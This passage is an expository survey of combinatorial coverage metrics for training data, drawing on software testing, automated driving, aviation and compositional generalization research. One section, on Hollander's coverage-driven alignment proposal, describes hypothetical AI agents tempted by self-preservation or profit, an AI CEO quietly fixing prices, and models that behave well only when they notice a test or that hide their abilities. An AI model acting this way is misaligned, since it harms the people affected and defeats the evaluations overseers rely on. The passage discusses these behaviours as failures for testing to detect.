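Raising the minimum number of examples makes the descriptions broader. With a minimum of 30, Welsh (10 examples) and story (15 examples) each have too few on their own. The single entry "Welsh" then replaces all nine pairs that include it, and the developer learns that the data needs more Welsh examples of every kind.

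Asudeh and colleagues also summarize coverage in one number, the *maximum covered level*. It is the largest number of attributes for which every combination of values from that many attributes appears at least the minimum number of times. The invented data has level 1 when the minimum is one, because every single value appears but some pairs do not. The level drops to 0 when the minimum is 30.

Asudeh and colleagues construct datasets in which the number of maximal uncovered patterns grows exponentially with the number of attributes, so no method can always list them quickly. They also prove that finding the smallest set of new examples needed to reach a given level is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice they use a greedy method, which repeatedly picks the example that fills the most gaps. *Chameleon* (2024) uses the same patterns, with the minimum set at 50 examples,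 to find under-represented groups and generate extra data for them.

### Why counting stops at pairs or triples

The number of t-way cells for $k$ attributes with $v$ values each is

$$\binom{k}{t}\, v^t$$

The first factor counts the ways to choose $t$ attributes, and the second counts the combinations of their values. The table gives the result for 20 attributes with five values each, which is a modest labelling scheme for text. The last column is calculated for 10,000 examples spread as evenly as possible.

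| Attributes fixed | Cells | Examples per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 4,750 | 400 |
| 3 | 142,500 | 80 |
| 4 | 3,028,125 | 16 |
| 5 | 48,450,000 | 3.2 |
| All 20 | about 95 trillion | almost none |

If each cell needs at least 30 examples, this dataset could fill every triple only if its examples were perfectly balanced, and it could not fill every 4-way cell. A larger dataset could, but a developer would still have to interpret three million 4-way cells. No realistic dataset could come close to filling all the full cells. Even the two million prompts of the Olmo 3 Instruct mix would fill at most about one in 44 million.

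Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) show the difference with six photographs of a motorway near Munich in their paper on *nn-dependability-kit*, a software toolbox for checking neural networks in cars. They label each photograph by weather (three values), day or night, lane (two values), curve of the road (three values) and wet or dry surface. These attributes make 72 full cells, and the six photographs cover 6 of them, or 8.3%. Full coverage would take at least 72 photographs here, and over a trillion with 40 attributes.

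The same photographs cover 32 of 57 pairs, or 56%. Each picture contains ten pairs, so a few well-chosen pictures add many new pairs. The toolbox suggests next photographing a dry right-hand bend from the inner lane on a cloudy night, which would add seven new pairs and raise coverage to 68%.

Even careful testers miss a larger share of combinations when each combination involves more variables. Engineers at NASA wrote nearly 7,500 tests for a spacecraft's software by conventional methods. NIST's *Combinatorial coverage examples* reports that these tests covered 94% of pairs, 83% of triples and 67% of 4-way combinations.

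### Few factors cause most software faults

Most software failures depend on only a few conditions at once, so there is a reason to stop at pairs besides keeping the numbers manageable. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, studied 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier records. Among 109 sufficiently detailed medical device recalls, testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws, and the most complex flaw needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six.

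NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls this the interaction rule. The proportions vary widely between programs. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies attribute 29% to 82% of faults to a single parameter, 6% to 47% to two, 2% to 19% to three and 1% to 7% to four. The study also examined 295,624 sets of tests and found that the share of combinations a set covers is a valid predictor of how many faults it detects.

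There is good reason to doubt that the rule carries over to fine-tuning data. A programmer writes explicit conditions, and a fault is often in one of them, such as an altitude of zero together with a low volume. A neural network can combine many weak cues in one decision, with no line of code limiting how many. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo also restrict their argument to inputs with a small set of discrete values and to behaviour that doesn't depend on complex sequences of events. But a label like "medicine" covers very different requests, and a long conversation is a complex sequence of events.

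More fundamentally, the rule is about tests, which are used to find faults already in a program, whereas training examples help create a model's behaviour. A model may handle an unseen pair correctly because of what it learned elsewhere, or mishandle a pair it has seen many times, and the history of software faults is little help in predicting either.

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides some direct evidence from models that answer questions about pictures. The study altered each picture in 20 ways (five kinds of change at four strengths) and the wording of each question in 20 ways, then tried all 400 combinations. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under every change applied alone, 26% to 29% failed under at least one combination. A set of 25 combinations that covered all pairs of attribute values found only 53% to 57% of these failing questions. Another 25, chosen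 based on where other models had failed, found about 80%.

These results show that learned models have failures that pair coverage can miss. However, the gaps were in tests of finished models, so they are not evidence of what a gap in training data would do.

Part of the reason is how Wan and Wang divided up the attributes. For the 25-combination sets, they treated the kind and strength of each change as separate attributes, making four in total. A failure that occurs only with one kind of blur at one strength and one kind of typing error at one strength therefore depends on a 4-way combination. If they had treated each kind of change at each strength as a single value, there would be two attributes with 20 values each, and covering all pairs would take all 400 combinations.

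The same thing happens with the invented fine-tuning data. Merging topic and language into one attribute with 12 values ("Welsh cooking", "Spanish law") turns many old triples into pairs. There are now 66 possible pairs, and the data contains 25 of them. Pair coverage drops from 79% to 38%, although the examples are the same. Scores for two datasets are therefore comparable only if both use the same attributes and values.

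### Covering arrays

A *covering array* is a set of examples in which every possible t-way combination appears at least once. To cover all pairs, it needs at least as many examples as the largest table of pairs has cells. In the running example that is topic by language, with 12 cells, and 12 examples are enough:

| | English | Spanish | Welsh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | question, comply | command, refuse | story, comply |
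| Medicine | command, comply | story, refuse | question, refuse |
| Law | story, refuse | question, comply | command, comply |
| Chemistry | question, refuse | command, comply | story, refuse |

These 12 examples contain all 53 pairs and 48 of the 102 triples. The dataset of 200 examples contains 42 pairs and 38 triples.

The savings grow with the number of attributes. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, describe a cockpit with on-off buttons. Ten buttons have 1,024 settings, but six tests cover every pair of button positions. In general, the smallest number of tests for $k$ buttons is the smallest $N$ for which

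$$k \leq \binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2 \rceil}$$

where $\lceil N/2 \rceil$ is half of $N$, rounded up. Ten tests are therefore enough for as many as 126 buttons.

*Using Combinatorial Optimization to Design a High quality LLM Solution* (2024) uses this idea for applications built on language models, choosing a small set of attribute combinations that covers the pairs of interest. For fine-tuning data, a covering array is best used as a plan for which cells to fill, with many examples in each. Twelve examples would teach a model little, and any accidental pattern among them would fit the data as well as the intended one. For instance, the only English chemistry question in the array above gets a refusal.

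Software testers can try any combination of inputs, but people building a training dataset cannot pair requests and responses freely, because each response has to be right for its request. To fill the cell for cooking, Spanish, command and refuse, someone has to think of a Spanish cooking command that a model should refuse. If they label a request for a harmless recipe "refuse" just to fill the cell, they raise the coverage score but teach the model to over-refuse.

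### What counts as possible

Some combinations cannot occur, and counting them as missing makes the score too low. Testers exclude them with rules called *constraints*. In *nn-dependability-kit*, one constraint rules out sunny weather at night, which reduces the number of possible pairs from 57 to 56.

A constraint on three attributes may not remove any pairs of values. Qin and colleagues give the example of a system with three operating systems, three browsers, two kinds of network and two databases, which makes 36 configurations. A rule that Linux with Internet Explorer can't use a local network removes two configurations, but every pair of values still appears among the remaining 34, and nine tests cover all the pairs.

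Constraints can also combine to exclude combinations that nobody listed. If every Welsh request is a question, and questions never call for a refusal, then Welsh–refuse is impossible too. A program has to work out these implied exclusions, or it will report gaps that no example can fill. Serra and colleagues note that forbidding some pairs changes finding the smallest covering array from an easy problem to an NP-hard one.

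For text, the harder problem is deciding which combinations to forbid. A developer might declare that cooking requests never deserve a refusal, but someone could ask for a recipe meant to poison a guest. The constraint would raise pair coverage of the invented data from 42/53 to 42/52, or 81%, with no change in the data. It would also remove a real gap from the list, and later counts would miss that gap too.

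Another option is to count a combination as possible only if it appears in the training data or in the sample from use. Kuhn, Raunak and Kacker consider this reasonable when the data is very large and real-world limits rule out many combinations, but they warn that other cases need a wider definition. A small driving simulation might include snow on cloudy days and dry roads on sunny days but never snow on a sunny day, which drivers will encounter.

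By this narrower standard, the running example has 45 possible pairs, the 42 in training plus the three found only in the sample, so coverage is 93%. The count excludes eight of the 11 missing pairs, including story–comply. All 15 story requests in the training data get refusals, so a model could learn to refuse every request inside a piece of fiction, and the 93% coverage figure would not reflect this.

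## Coverage in driving and aviation, and how well it predicts error

Engineers who build automated cars and aircraft systems also have to decide which combinations count as possible, and regulators expect them to justify their decisions. They first write down an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system has to work, such as weather, road type and speed. They then divide each condition into bins, remove combinations that cannot occur and check which of the rest appear in their data.

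For conventional life-critical aviation software, engineers check that their tests exercise the conditions and decisions in the code. Kuhn, Raunak and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets*, point out that this method doesn't suit neural networks, where the inputs matter more than the code. They add that accidents involve several conditions at once, as when a camera failed to recognize a white truck against a bright sky.

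The practice of measuring data coverage is well developed in driving and aviation, but there is less evidence that gaps in the data predict errors. Most of that evidence comes from image classifiers, and some of it is contradictory.

### Counting motorway scenarios

De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, counted driving situations in highD, a set of drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways. They treated each vehicle in turn as the automated car, and a program sorted what happened around it into ten categories, such as another vehicle cutting in ahead. The program also tagged details, such as whether a nearby vehicle was a truck or was braking. The ten categories and 18 possible tags make 180 combinations, and the team found over 200,000 scenarios to sort into them.

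Coverage counts each cell's scenarios only up to a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 10, coverage was 100%. With a minimum of 100, it is 97% based on the team's counts, because nine cells have fewer than 100 scenarios. Some of the riskier combinations are rare even in this very large dataset. In the three smallest cells, the automated car changes lane while a vehicle near it does too. These cells have 12, 13 and 15 scenarios, while the largest cell has 102,308.

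None of the 18 tags describes weather or light, so the recordings could reach 100% coverage without including a rainy day. De Gelder and colleagues warn that full coverage may be neither possible nor necessary. For example, a vehicle is unlikely to cut in from another lane on a single-lane road.

The team also checked the ten categories against the recordings and found that none applied about a quarter of the time. Adding a category for having no vehicle ahead would bring the share of time described to 100%, but so would adding two vague categories, "driving on a motorway" and "driving elsewhere". False detections also raise this share. A developer could run the same check on text by measuring the share of prompts that get no informative label.

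A cell contains many situations, and a single example may miss the dangerous ones. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) presents a testing tool that chooses combinations to cover as many feasible pairs as possible, then turns each combination into a simulated drive, with "cloudy", for instance, becoming a random cloud cover between 0.3 and 1.0. If the drive goes well, the tool adds another vehicle aimed at a point on the car's path and tries different starting distances. The tool found drives in which Baidu's Apollo 6 driving software hit crossing pedestrians or could not make a simple right turn.

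De Gelder and colleagues distinguish between the conditions engineers design a car for and those it meets on the road. A carmaker can keep the two similar by restricting where the car drives itself. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot has much less control, because people can type whatever they like.

### Completeness and representativeness in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to show that their test data is complete and representative enough to cover the whole operational design domain. Data is *complete* if it includes every required combination, and *representative* if conditions occur in the right proportions. EASA does not say how to measure either, but researchers at the German Aerospace Center have proposed a method for each.

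*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) examines completeness of coverage for VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The paper divides the system's five inputs into bins: 100 for the difference in altitude, 32 for each aircraft's vertical speed, 60 for the seconds until closest approach and 9 for the previous advice. These make 55,296,000 combinations, which the paper reduces to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and by ignoring the previous advice.

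The team then used physics to rule out more. An altitude difference of more than 1,500 feet is outside the domain, and one under 100 feet counts as a near-collision. Since the pilot can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute, the largest altitude difference that can still become a near-collision in $\tau$ seconds is

$$h_{\max}(\tau) = \min\left(1500,\ 100 + \frac{3200}{60}\,\tau\right)$$

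With ten seconds left, for example, aircraft more than about 633 feet apart vertically are safe. The team also excluded aircraft that were already moving apart, which left 76,416 combinations.

Nearly two million rows of simulation data filled only 2,001 of these cells, or 2.6%. Before the physical exclusions, the data filled 6,455 of 192,000 cells, or 3.4%, so more than two thirds of those 6,455 cells did not matter for safety. The team had not designed the simulations with coverage in mind, and the program's list of empty cells shows which simulations to run next.

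The physical exclusions are easy to defend, but they removed only 60% of the combinations left by the two earlier simplifications, which had removed 99.7% and are harder to defend. Since the previous advice is one of the system's inputs, the system might give bad advice only after a particular earlier instruction, and this table would not show whether anyone had tested that. Developers who label text cannot use physical limits to justify excluding combinations.

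Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient for safety. They count a cell as covered once a single data point falls in it, which shows that someone tested the system under those conditions but not that it behaved correctly.

A companion paper, *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), deals with representativeness. The team compared the distribution of each input with a target distribution, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence and Cramér's V, a measure of difference that does not grow with the size of the dataset. A sister system that advises on turns takes bearing, the direction to the other aircraft, as an input.

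| Input | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |
| Altitude difference | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Bearing | 99.41% | 1.12 (fail) | 0.28 (moderate) |

The altitude data filled nearly 90% of the bins, but most of it lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target distribution spread out to 2,800 feet. The divergence heavily penalizes empty bins, which is partly why the two measures disagree. Experts chose the target by assumption, and the team acknowledges that real encounters concentrate at small altitude differences, so the mismatch may be partly due to the target.

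Developers of fine-tuning data face the same choice of target. Matching real use would leave very few examples of rare harmful requests, while giving every combination the same number of examples would give those requests far more than their share of real use. The aviation method checks proportions before combinations, because data added to correct the proportions changes which combinations are present. But filling in missing combinations also changes the proportions, so developers may have to repeat both checks.

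### Rotated digits

Cody, Lanus and colleagues used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, to test whether missing combinations predict errors. They trained a neural network on 9,000 upright images, then tested it on 10,000 images at each of six rotation angles. It was 99% accurate on upright images.

They gave each image four attributes:

- the digit
- whether the digit belongs to the group with a closed loop (0, 6, 8 and 9)
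- the average brightness, in four levels
- a region on a map that a second network had learned

The second network was an autoencoder, which learns to compress images and rebuild them. The team trained it on upright digits, reduced its compressed version of each image to two numbers and divided the resulting square into 25 regions.

The team called an image covered if all six of its pairs of values occurred among the upright images, and uncovered otherwise. They also calculated the coverage difference between the upright and rotated sets in both directions.

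| Rotation | Accuracy, all images | Covered images | Uncovered images | Test pairs absent from training | Training pairs absent from test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 95% | 96% | 81% | 7% | 4% |
| 30° | 75% | 76% | 51% | 5% | 6% |
| 45° | 44% | 49% | 18% | 10% | 9% |
| 60° | 27% | 31% | 10% | 7% | 15% |
| 75° | 20% | 24% | 9% | 7% | 25% |
| 90° | 17% | 21% | 9% | 9% | 28% |

Accuracy was much lower on uncovered images at every angle, so a missing pair was a useful predictor of error. But at 45 degrees, the network also got about half of the covered images wrong, and these made up about three quarters of all its errors. Filling in every missing pair would therefore have left accuracy far below the level for upright images.

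The results for whole datasets are weaker. The share of test pairs absent from training barely rose as accuracy fell, though it should rise if gaps cause errors. It was 7% both at 15 degrees, where the network was 95% accurate, and at 75 degrees, where it was 20% accurate. Across the six angles, its correlation with accuracy is −0.44, which could easily be chance with so few points. The share of training pairs absent from the test images has a stronger correlation, −0.88, but it counts material the test does not need, so it does little to support the idea that gaps cause errors. One possible explanation for the stronger correlation is that rotated digits crowd into fewer regions of the map, which makes different digits harder to tell apart.

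The correlation between coverage and error also depended on including the learned region as an attribute. Without it, Cody, Lanus and colleagues found no correlation, because rotating a digit hardly changes its brightness and doesn't change whether it has a loop. Someone who had chosen only the three simpler attributes would have had no warning that upright training images were a problem. The attribute that mattered was the angle of rotation, and the region was an imperfect proxy for it.

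The other attributes still helped. When the team counted an image as uncovered if its region contained any uncovered image, the difference in accuracy at 45 degrees shrank from 31 percentage points to 16. At 75 and 90 degrees, accuracy was slightly higher on the images counted as uncovered this way than on the rest. This is good evidence for counting pairs as well as single values.

However, two of the four attributes depend on the correct answer, so a developer can use them to sort labelled test images but not to warn about a new image whose digit nobody has identified. The same problem arises for text when an attribute depends on the desired response.

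### Does filling the gaps help?

The team also fine-tuned the upright-digit network on images rotated by 60, 75 or 90 degrees. Training only on uncovered images did not improve it, and mixing 50 or 100 of them into a random sample gave worse results than the random sample alone.

Adding images from the same regions as the uncovered ones worked better. These mixtures started with higher accuracy than random samples and appeared to improve faster. Cody, Lanus and colleagues suggest that a few isolated, unusual examples distort what the network has learned, while examples from the surrounding region connect the unusual cases to the ordinary ones. If the same holds for fine-tuning data, writing a few unusual examples to cover a missing attribute combination may do harm, but experiments on images of digits can't settle that.

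Accuracy was also higher with broader training data. A network trained at 0, 15 and 30 degrees had an overall accuracy of about 85% on images at 30, 45 and 60 degrees, compared with 73% for one trained only at 15 degrees. The share of test pairs absent from training was almost the same, at 7.0% and 7.8%, but the number of uncovered images fell from 1,337 to 232 out of 30,000. The broader set also had a third more images and included one of the test angles, so better coverage may not have caused the improvement.

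### Planes in aerial photographs

Aerial photographs provide a more realistic test. *Certification in Operational Environments* (2020) describes a model that learned to detect planes in about 22,000 images from southern California. Its performance dropped significantly on about 10,000 images from the north of the state. A model trained on northern images showed no such drop on southern ones.

Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) compared the combinations in the two sets. When the model was trained on southern images and tested on northern ones, the transfer that failed, 12% of the test combinations were absent from training, compared with 2% in the successful transfer from north to south. The northern set also covered more of all possible combinations (93%, against 83%) with fewer than half as many images, so the number of images would have been a poor guide.

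This pattern is expected if gaps cause errors, but it conflicts with the digit results. The measure that followed accuracy for digits, the share of training combinations absent from the test set, would be 2% for the failed transfer and 12% for the successful one, so relying on it would have meant picking the wrong model. The California result is also only one comparison between two datasets, and a random guess would have had a 50% chance of identifying the worse transfer.

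In a 2024 presentation, Lanus and colleagues reported a more controlled experiment with RarePlanes, a set of satellite images of aircraft. They left chosen conditions out of an aircraft detector's training data, then tested whether the detector did worse on images with those conditions. They measured precision (the share of its detections that were planes) and recall (the share of planes it found). The table gives p-values, each the probability of seeing a difference at least as large if leaving out the condition had no effect.

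| Condition | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Biome, such as desert or forest | 0.0002 | 0.0007 |
| Hour of day | 0.0029 | 0.0011 |
| Image resolution | 0.0296 | 0.0237 |
| Season | 0.1493 | 0.0383 |
| Angle of the camera from vertical | 0.6406 | 0.2393 |

The evidence of an effect is strong for biome and hour of day, moderate for resolution, and borderline for season. There is no sign of an effect for camera angle. Because the team controlled what was missing, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the California comparison. However, p-values do not show how much performance fell, and a count of missing conditions would weight camera angle and biome equally.

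The effect of rare combinations is also hard to predict. In a 2025 pilot study of frequency coverage, Lanus and colleagues varied how unevenly combinations occurred in the training data, using one open dataset and several classical learning algorithms. More uneven data sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it. Standard methods for ranking the importance of each attribute did not predict which would happen, and adding more data did not always reduce the effect. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will do badly on a combination because it is rare in the training data.

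### The dispute over coverage and error

In *Structural coverage criteria for neural networks could be misleading* (2019), Li, Ma, Xu and Cao challenged structural coverage, a measurement of this kind that counts the patterns of internal activity a set of test inputs triggers in a network. They argued that most of the possible patterns come from adversarial inputs, which someone has altered to make the network fail, and very few from natural ones. They also reported that in their initial experiments with natural inputs, a test set's coverage did not correlate with the number of inputs the network got wrong.

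Cody, Lanus and colleagues replied that the coverage difference avoids the first problem because it compares two sets of real data and excludes combinations found in neither. They answered the second by citing their results for rotated digits, which they said "clearly falsify" the earlier experiments.

The reply to the first point is convincing, but the reply to the second is not. Li and co-authors measured activity inside the network, while Cody, Lanus and colleagues measured attributes of the images. The second group argues that counting over the data is equivalent to counting over a network's input layer, but they used four chosen attributes rather than the pixels that the classifier receives, and one of those attributes came from a separate network. Their results show that some form of coverage can track error on one dataset, but not that structural coverage does.

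Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, acknowledge that the usefulness of coverage depends heavily on the dataset. They trained three kinds of classifier on six public datasets, including ones on wine, rice, yeast and breast cancer. For each classifier, they separated the test examples it got right from those it got wrong, then measured the share of training combinations absent from each group. That share differed between the two groups for every classifier except one of those trained on yeast.

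They then tried to make coverage more reliable with metric learning, which transforms the attributes so that examples from different classes lie further apart. They tested pairs, triples and 4-way combinations on each dataset, for 18 comparisons in total. In ten, at least one of three metric-learning methods separated right from wrong answers better than the original attributes did. Five showed no significant difference, and in the other three, all on the rice data, the original attributes were better.

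These results may not show an ability to predict errors, for two reasons. First, the metric-learning methods used all the data, including the correct labels of the test examples, which would not be available for a real forecast. Second, the groups of right and wrong answers differed in size. The wine test sets had about 36 examples, and one classifier got about five of them wrong. Each example contains 78 pairs of attribute values, so five examples can contain at most 390 of the 1,950 possible pairs, while the 31 correct ones could contain many more. More training pairs will therefore be absent from the smaller group, whatever caused the errors.

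Cody and Freeman's procedure does not correct for the effect of group size. The one classifier that showed almost no difference was 48% accurate, so its groups of correctly and incorrectly classified examples were nearly equal in size, as we would expect if group size explained much of the result. A fairer test would compare groups of equal size, or check whether examples with an unseen combination were more often wrong, as the digit study did.

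### Hollander's proposal for alignment training

Yoav Hollander wants to use these methods for alignment training, which teaches a model what values to act on. He co-originated coverage-driven verification, which is the standard way to check chip designs and is also widely used for automated vehicles. He is the chief technology officer of Foretellix, which makes verification tools for those vehicles. His *Coverage-driven alignment* (Foretellix, 2026) responds to *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic's report on training with stories and documents about its model's principles.

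Hollander suggests attributes such as the type of temptation, the model's role, what it knows and how serious the consequences are. Developers would start with single values or pairs and vary everything else at random. He gives three illustrative cells:

| Cell | Failure rate | Tests run, as a share of those planned |
|---|---|---|
| AI researcher tempted by reputation | 5.2% | 95% |
| AI assistant tempted by self-preservation | 1.1% | 100% |
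| AI CEO tempted by profit | 0.5% | 23% |

The AI researcher tempted by reputation fails most often, so that combination needs more training. The AI CEO tempted by profit has the lowest failure rate, but the tests have covered that combination less than a quarter as often as planned, so its rate is the least certain of the three.

Developers would write a few training stories for each cell, train the model, test it and record the failures by cell. If they found a failure, such as an AI CEO quietly fixing prices with a competitor, they would vary the details to see how far the problem extends. They would then train on the whole area, not just the examples where the model failed, much as the digit network learned more from surrounding regions than from isolated images. After reinforcement learning on long tasks, they would test every cell again before deciding whether to release the model.

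This process relies on measured failures as well as coverage, so it could work even if gaps in the training data predicted error poorly. But it would find many failures only after the training run that a forecast is meant to avoid.

Foretellix's Effective Altruism Forum version of the essay opens with Hollander's warning that the proposal is "a methodology import argument, not a result". He says he knows the driving side well but that the alignment side is "reasoning by analogy". He also grants several serious objections.

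**Unknown dimensions.** Developers do not know all the relevant attributes in advance. If nobody has thought of price-fixing, there will be no cell for it, no stories about it and no check that would flag it. Hollander calls such omissions "spec bugs" and suggests searching antitrust cases and corporate scandals for ideas, as driving engineers search accident databases. This is harder for an AI CEO meant to run many kinds of business, because restaurants and vending-machine companies raise different problems. Developers might have to build a separate set of attributes for each kind of business, or organize the cells by type of harm.

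Testing an AI on a task as long as a CEO's job would require a simulated company with competitors, regulators and a board, where months of events pass within minutes. It would also require automatic checks for vaguely defined failures, such as hiding too much. Engineers who test automated driving face similar problems, but a collision is much easier to detect than a misleading report to a board.

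**Models that notice tests.** A model might behave well only when it recognizes a test. Hollander proposes randomizing details of the environment to make tests harder to distinguish from real use, but he expects an arms race as models improve. Randomization also would not stop a model from hiding its abilities in both tests and real use. In a follow-up, *When is misalignment just a bug?* (Foretellix, 2026), he is fairly confident that his field's tools can help with many kinds of misalignment, but much less confident that they can help with strategic deception.

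A reader also objected that covering more situations may be unnecessary if training gives a model good character, since experience does not make human CEOs more ethical. Hollander replied that developers would still need to find out where the character training had and had not worked. This is a reason to test broadly, but not necessarily to include training examples for every cell.

Hollander thinks coverage suits safety better than security. Safety engineers estimate how often accidents will happen in ordinary use and try to reduce that rate. A low average rate offers little protection in security, because an attacker can look for the one case that fails and use it every time. Hollander treats training a mostly well-behaved model as a safety problem and defending against an already misaligned model as a security problem.

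Most people who receive a needless refusal were not trying to cause one, so developers can usefully estimate how often over-refusal occurs in each cell. But someone who wants a harmful answer can keep changing the language, topic or form of the request until the model complies, so for under-refusal a single gap can matter far more than its share of ordinary requests would suggest.

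## When a model fills in a combination it never saw

A trained model responds to every input, including inputs with attribute combinations that never appeared in its training data. A missing combination does harm only if the model's response to it is wrong, which depends largely on whether the right response follows from the training responses for neighboring combinations.

### Effects that add and effects that interact

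Suppose people score answers to questions about amounts, such as how much salt to use. Write $r(a,b)$ for the score, where $a$ is the topic (0 for cooking, 1 for a second topic) and $b$ is 1 if the answer gives an exact amount and 0 if it is vague. The training data has scores for three of the four cells:

| | Vague amount | Exact amount |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 2 | 5 |
| Second topic | 3 | ? |

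An exact amount adds 3 points for cooking. If it adds 3 points for the second topic too, the missing score is

$$r(1,1) = r(1,0) + r(0,1) - r(0,0) = 3 + 5 - 2 = 6$$

If the second topic is gardening, this is probably about right, since someone who asks how much fertilizer to use wants a number. But suppose the second topic is prescription drugs, and the model doesn't know the person's weight, illnesses or other medicines. People might then score an exact dose at −4, even if the other three scores were the same as before. The interaction is the difference between the true score and the additive prediction:

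$$I = r(1,1) - r(1,0) - r(0,1) + r(0,0) = -4 - 3 - 5 + 2 = -10$$

For gardening, $I$ is zero. With a million more examples from the three known cells, we could estimate the 2, the 5 and the 3 more precisely, but we would still learn nothing about $I$. A model that had learned "exact amounts are better" would give its highest score to the worst answer in the table. This matters for reward models because human preferences do contain such interactions.

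A pretrained model also has information from outside the table, such as text about overdoses. It may use this to fill the missing cell correctly, but when the answer depends on values, it may give whatever answer pretraining happened to make likely.

When effects do add, the 12 cells in a table of four topics and three languages depend on only six numbers: a baseline, three differences between topics and two between languages. Six cells are therefore enough to work out the rest, provided they are well placed. If cooking and law appear only in English, while medicine and chemistry appear only in Welsh and Spanish, the data fills six cells and includes every topic and language. But a low score for the second group could then be due to either its topics or its languages. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) uses the term *connected support* for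 the requirement that no group of elements appears only in isolation from the rest.

### Why a network would add

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) prove in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* that kernel models have to fill empty cells by adding, assuming that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many elements they share. Kernel models keep their internal features fixed and learn only how much weight to give each one. They approximate how some neural networks learn, including during fine-tuning under certain conditions.

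With two attributes, such a model's output for a pair in the training data is

$$f(z_1, z_2) = f_1(z_1) + f_2(z_2) + f_{12}(z_1, z_2)$$

The last term is specific to each pair, so the model can fit any training table, however many interactions it contains. For a pair that never occurred, there is no last term, and the output is $f_1 + f_2$. The model's prediction for the missing cell in the table above is the same whether the topic is gardening or drugs.

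Even when effects really do add, the pair-specific term causes errors, because it absorbs part of what the other two terms should have learned. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*. In their example, each of two elements has a hidden value from −4 to 4, and the right answer is the sum. The training data contains every pair in which at least one element comes from a chosen set of $p$ values that average zero. For unseen pairs, the model outputs the right answer multiplied by

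$$m = \frac{pS}{1 + (p-2)S}$$

where $S$ measures how strongly the features represent each single element. At its maximum of 0.5, they represent nothing else and $m$ is 1. If $S$ is 0.4 and the training set is built around one value, the model predicts 4 for 3 + 3. If it is built around five values, the prediction improves to about 5.5.

With three attributes, the model can also add a term for any pair it has seen. It can therefore learn a rule in which one attribute, the context, determines which of the other two decides the answer. It can apply this rule to new triples as long as each pair of context and feature occurred in training. This is a reason to count pairs, because a missing triple matters less when the data contains the pairs that interact.

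However, the pairs alone don't guarantee success. In the hardest version of this task, the held-out block of combinations was so large that the context alone predicted two thirds of the training answers. Deep image networks learned this spurious correlation, so they did worse than chance on the missing combinations. They did better than chance when the held-out blocks were smaller. The networks' answers to unseen sums also showed the predicted shrinkage. Lippl and Stachenfeld did not test large language models, whose features may already represent some interactions.

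### SCAN, CFQ and compound divergence

*Compositional generalization* is a model's ability to handle new combinations of familiar elements. An early benchmark for it was SCAN, which Lake and Baroni published in 2018. In SCAN, a model reads a command such as "turn left twice and jump" and outputs the sequence of actions.

*Measuring Compositional Generalization* (Keysers, Schärli and colleagues, 2019) introduced a larger dataset called CFQ. It has 239,357 questions on subjects such as films and companies, and the model has to translate each into a database query. A program generated the questions from 443 rules and recorded which rules it had combined, so the team knew exactly which combinations each part of the data contained.

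They used this record to divide the data so that single elements were equally common in training and test, but their combinations were as different as possible. For example, a model might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then face "Who produced Inception?" in the test. Compound divergence measures the difference:

$$D_C = 1 - \sum_k p_k^{0.1}\, q_k^{0.9}$$

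where $p_k$ is the weighted share of combination $k$ in the training data and $q_k$ its share in the test data. It is 0 when the shares match and 1 when the two sets have no combination in common.

Because the exponent on $p_k$ is small, whether a combination appears in the training data matters more than how often it appears. A combination that makes up half of the test data contributes 0.5 to the sum if it also makes up half of the training data, 0.34 if it makes up only 1%, and nothing if it is absent. For single elements, the team used exponents of 0.5, which penalize any mismatch more evenly, and kept their divergence at or below 0.02.

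The table gives the accuracy of three kinds of network on a random split of the data and on a split that maximized compound divergence (about 0.7).

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, maximum | SCAN, random | SCAN, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4% | 14.9% | 99.9% | 6.1% |
| Transformer | 98.5% | 17.9% | 100.0% | 1.1% |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0% | 18.9% | 99.9% | 1.2% |

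Between these extremes, accuracy on CFQ fell as divergence rose. Divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in question and query length explained only 11% to 22%. The networks stayed above 95% on random divisions with a tenth of the training data, so too few examples did not cause the drop.

This is an early measured link between missing combinations and failure, and a strong one, because the team changed the combinations while holding the individual elements almost constant. But the networks were small and not pretrained, and the questions were generated by a program. *-CFQ* (2020) reports that the same relationship held for architectures designed to generalize to new combinations. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) extended the method to datasets that were not program-generated, requiring only that each individual element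 appear at least once in training.

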